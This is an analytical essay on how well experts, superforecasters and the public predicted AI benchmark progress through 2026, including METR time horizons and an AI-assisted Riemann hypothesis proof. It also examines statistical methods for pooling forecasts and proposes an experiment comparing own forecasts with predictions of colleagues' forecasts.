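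Two good results from one person could be luck, but a larger group has also done fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the scores AI systems reached. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. The median forecast was also about right on RE-Bench, which tests AI research tasks, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking. On OSWorld, which tests computer use, the median forecast was 60%. Epoch AI called this fairly close when the best result was listed as 66.3%, but later corrected that result to 72.6%, which doubled the error.

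In all of these questions, as in the XPT's, people gave their own forecasts. The forecasts were bad in 2021, poor in 2022 and decent for 2025, so the kind of question can't be the main reason for the errors. How far ahead people were forecasting probably matters more. Predicting one year ahead from a recent score leaves less room for error than predicting three years ahead, and by 2025 forecasters had also seen several years of faster progress than expected.

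### A Millennium Prize problem in three years

The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. In the 2023 ESPAI, researchers estimated that AI was about 27 years from solving long-standing problems like these. In 2025, the median LEAP expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved with AI in November 2026.

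ESPAI's date was off by a wide margin, but it marked the point, 27 years out, at which success became as likely as not, so the forecast left some chance of an earlier solution. Stretching the sample HLMI curve from earlier in this report so that it crosses 50% at 27 years gives about a 3% chance of success within the first three years. The pooled answers of many researchers would be more spread out, which would make that chance somewhat higher. Even so, the forecast implies that the respondents as a group thought a solution by 2026 very unlikely.

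LEAP's experts put the chance at 60% by 2040. Now that the event has happened, that forecast has a Brier penalty of 0.16, against 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. They still didn't expect it so soon. If the chance is the same every year, 60% by 2040 is about 6% a year, and the proof arrived little more than a year after the survey. LEAP's question was also easier to satisfy than ESPAI's, because it counted substantial help, and its experts answered in 2025, after two more years of progress. The contrast therefore doesn't show that LEAP's panel or format is better.

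### Time horizons in 2026

In spring 2026 LEAP asked what the longest time horizon of any model on METR's software tasks would be by the end of the year, at a success rate of 80%. METR explains the measure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to do it. They then fit a curve showing how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and find the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. A three-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model works.

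The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of the record at the end of December of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for the Mythos preview. The public's forecast was therefore already too low, and a later model would exceed the experts' forecast if it beat Mythos by more than 18 minutes.

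*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next large update, estimates time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new set of harder tasks. That estimate uses a 50% success rate, so it can't be compared with LEAP's forecasts. But the update also reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon kept that pace after May, it passed 3.5 hours within three weeks, reached eight hours in early October and will be near 14 hours by the end of December. LEAP's median forecasts for reaching eight hours were 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

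The error seems to have arisen because the answers of hundreds of panelists averaged out to the field's best-known trend line just as the trend was getting steeper. The forecast rise from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours at the end of the year implies a doubling every 7.1 months. Horizons had doubled at almost the same rate, a little less than twice a year, from 2019 through 2025 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

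Cotra, who now works at METR, had looked at the same trend in January, raised the result a little and predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March she thought this was much too conservative, because a model released after the forecast already had a measured horizon of about 12 hours. The 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November is close to her original number and well within her range of 15 to 40 hours. But the tasks had changed in between, and a model should have a shorter horizon on harder tasks. Whether Cotra was too cautious in January or overcorrected in March therefore depends on the tasks used, and forecasters can't know in advance how a benchmark will change.

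Several people have questioned METR's time horizon measure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling times moved by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. For the Mythos preview, that means anything from 1.3 to about 7 hours. LEAP's forecasters were predicting METR's published number, so this doesn't affect their scores, only what we can conclude about AI from that number. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a steady doubling of the horizon doesn't mean steady progress.

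Naam (2026) makes a more basic criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He uses scores on other benchmarks to estimate that the 80% horizon had reached 26.7 hours by 1 September, then compares this with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. By his ratios, the horizon on real work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The 26.7-hour estimate is probably too high, since METR directly measured about the same horizon two months later at a 50% success rate, a much easier standard, though on harder tasks. Even so, the gap between benchmark tasks and messy office work is large, and METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs. LEAP's panelists may have greatly underestimated progress on the benchmark without underestimating how useful AI would be.

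### Why pooling doesn't remove a shared error

A very simple model explains why the XPT's medians beat most individuals and still missed the AI results. Let T be the true value, such as the score on a benchmark, and xᵢ the forecast of person i:

xᵢ = T + b + eᵢ

expected squared error of the average of n forecasts = b² + σ²/n

Here b is an error that everyone shares, for example because they all extend the same outdated trend. The other error, eᵢ, is specific to each person, averages zero and has variance σ². Suppose the shared error is an underestimate of the score by 20 points, and individual errors have a standard deviation of 15 points.

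| Forecasters | Squared error from b | Squared error from individual errors | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 225 | 25.0 points |
| 25 | 400 | 9 | 20.2 points |
| 2,500 | 400 | 0.09 | 20.0 points |

Increasing the number of forecasters from one to 25 removes nearly all the error that pooling can remove. Adding another 2,475 improves the forecast by only a fifth of a point. The trend rule in the XPT has no individual errors, which helps to explain why it was hard to beat even with a pooled forecast.

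If the organiser instead asks an expected-consensus question, people who know their colleagues perfectly will answer with the average forecast, about T + b, and miss the truth by the same 20 points. If they misjudge their colleagues by d, they will answer T + b + d. Asking the XPT's participants only what others would say should therefore have repeated their misses on AI and added a second error. Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting T + b, and the surprisingly popular rule can reduce b only if enough respondents know something that the others don't.

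Experts' errors about what their colleagues believe could cancel part of their errors about AI progress. In the 2022 survey of NLP researchers, respondents thought that 47% of the field believed in scaling, when 17% did. If XPT participants also thought their colleagues were more optimistic about AI than they were, their predictions of each other could, by luck, have come closer to the later scores than their own forecasts did. The XPT's data may show whether this happened, since the same people forecast both the events and each other's answers.

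### Discussion that looks for the disagreement

Discussion can spread an important fact that only a few people know and so reduce the group's shared error. It can also spread mistakes, turning individual errors into shared ones. Organisers who use discussion usually ask for estimates before and after it, so that the first set is independent.

The XPT tested this method at length, and its participants hardly changed their forecasts. It had no comparison group that forecast without discussion, so its results can't show how much discussion changed the accuracy of the pooled forecasts.

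The Forecasting Research Institute used discussion differently in its project with 22 forecasters. The concerned group and the sceptics worked together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. The institute reports that the concerned group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, which differ slightly from the figures Karger gave.

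There is a limit to how much such a question can be expected to change anyone's mind. Suppose a concerned participant at 20% would go up to 35% if AI passed some dangerous test by 2030, and thinks there is a 30% chance that it will. The estimate after a failed test, y, has to balance this:

0.3 × 35% + 0.7 × y = 20%

so y is about 13.6%. A sceptic at 0.12% might go up to 0.3% after the same test, a proportionally larger change, and the two would still be more than a hundredfold apart. A question that both sides accept as important need not bring them together. It does tell an organiser what to watch, and unlike a forecast for 2100 it can be scored within a few years. For distant AI questions I think this is the best reason to hold a discussion, and a better one than the hope that people will converge.

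### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as their pooled forecast. Markets have predicted US presidential elections about as accurately as voters asked who they expect to win, but those forecasts resolve within months.

A long wait for payment pushes a contract's price below the probability that traders assign to the event. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 2050 if AGI exists by then. If safe investments earn 4% a year, a dollar in 24 years is worth 39 cents today, so a trader who sees a 50% chance should pay no more than about 20 cents. A reader who took the price for a probability would think traders saw a 20% chance. The market can fix this by paying interest on the money traders put in, but interest can't correct for the risk of extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the payout.

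Traders in a prediction market about 2050 can sell before then, so they care about what others will pay next year, and the market becomes another way of asking people to predict each other. Betting money also doesn't remove an error that all the traders share. For AI, markets suit questions about the next year or two, such as benchmark scores or company revenues. On those questions, they could reveal what an engineer with unpublished results knows, if the employer allows the engineer to trade.

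### Weighting people by their record

An organiser who knows how accurate people are can give more weight to the more accurate ones. If people's errors are independent, with no shared error, the best weights are proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the typical size of a person's errors. Someone whose errors are half as large therefore gets four times the weight. Atanasov and Himmelstein also rank past accuracy above the other known signs of forecasting skill.

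Giving more weight to forecasters with better records would have made the combined forecasts on the XPT's AI questions less accurate. The superforecasters had excellent records, but they had earned them over short periods and mostly on questions about politics and economics. Those records were a poor guide to forecasting AI, where the pace was changing. Weighting superforecasters and experts equally gives the four AI results an average probability of 17%. Giving superforecasters three times the weight of experts lowers it to 13%.

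The organiser could instead use only records on AI questions. But with just four related results, many of the top-ranked forecasters would simply be those who were most enthusiastic about AI in 2022, and they would have looked like the worst forecasters had progress stalled. LEAP's monthly questions will eventually provide a much longer record, but it would still cover a few years at most. The XPT has so far found no sign that accuracy over such periods is associated with any particular view of the long-run risks.

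### Pushing averages away from 50%

When people hold different pieces of evidence, their average is too timid. Suppose three forecasters each start from even odds and each finds one separate clue that raises the chance to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who had all three clues would multiply the odds and get (7/3)³, about 12.7 to 1, or 93%. The average of the three forecasts is still 70%. Forecasters correct for this by raising the pooled odds to some power a:

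p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

In the example, setting a to 3 gives the right answer. But if all three had found the same clue, the right answer would be 70% and a should be 1. The correction depends on how much of the evidence is shared, which an organiser has to estimate from earlier questions with known outcomes.

The resolved AI forecasts show what happens with a value of 2.

| Forecast of something that happened | Before | After |
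|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts: AI helps solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 | 60% | 69% |
| XPT experts: Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 0.9% |
| XPT superforecasters: Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 0.06% |

The correction slightly improves the first forecast and makes the other two, which were already bad misses, much worse. These are only three cases, picked because they resolved, and over hundreds of questions the gains might outweigh such losses. But AI forecasters read the same papers and follow the same trend lines, so they share much of their evidence. For questions decades away, there is also nothing to estimate *a* from, so I would leave those averages uncorrected.

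### An experiment that nobody has run

No study has randomly assigned AI experts to forecast either an outcome or their colleagues' forecasts of it, and then checked both sets of answers against the outcome. The closest is the 2021 reciprocal scoring experiment, in which members of the public did about equally well whether they competed to match the actual outcomes or the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The surveys of NLP researchers and of views on AI experience asked the same people for their own answers and their predictions of others' answers, mostly on questions that have no outcome yet.

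LEAP could run the missing experiment with its present panel. It would need about 300 experts and 120 yes-or-no questions about AI, asked over two years and each resolving within three months to two years. For each question, the organisers would split the experts at random. Half would answer "What is the probability that this happens?" and half would answer "What will be the median probability given by the experts in the other half?" Each expert would do both tasks over the two years, but never for the same question. The organisers would pay the first half by their Brier scores and the second by how close they came to the median. They would publish no results until the end, so nobody could look up what colleagues had said.

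The main outcome would be the difference in Brier penalty between the two medians, averaged over all the questions. With 150 experts per version and individual answers that vary by about 20 percentage points, chance moves each median by about two points, which is small enough. The number of questions matters more. If the two medians typically differ by five points on questions near 50%, their penalties differ by about 0.05 on each question, in one direction or the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.02, at the usual 5% significance level, the study needs

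(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 / 0.02)² = 49 questions

That assumes the questions are independent, and the XPT's four AI results show that they won't be. If the differences have a correlation of only 0.01 between questions, 120 questions provide as much information as 55 independent ones. For the same reason, recruiting more experts would not make up for having only 20 questions.

The organisers should also record the direction of each miss. If most of the error is shared, both medians will be too high or too low on the same questions, and the expected-consensus version will be no more accurate. If the expected-consensus version is clearly more accurate, the experts know something about their colleagues' evidence that they leave out of their own forecasts, and the model above is wrong about them.

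A second analysis could draw random groups of five experts from each half and compare their medians. Thinking about what others will say may lead people to drop their more eccentric ideas, which would make each answer more accurate. Those ideas already cancel out in a median of 150 forecasts, but a government adviser who can reach only five experts might get a more accurate forecast by asking them what the rest of the field thinks.
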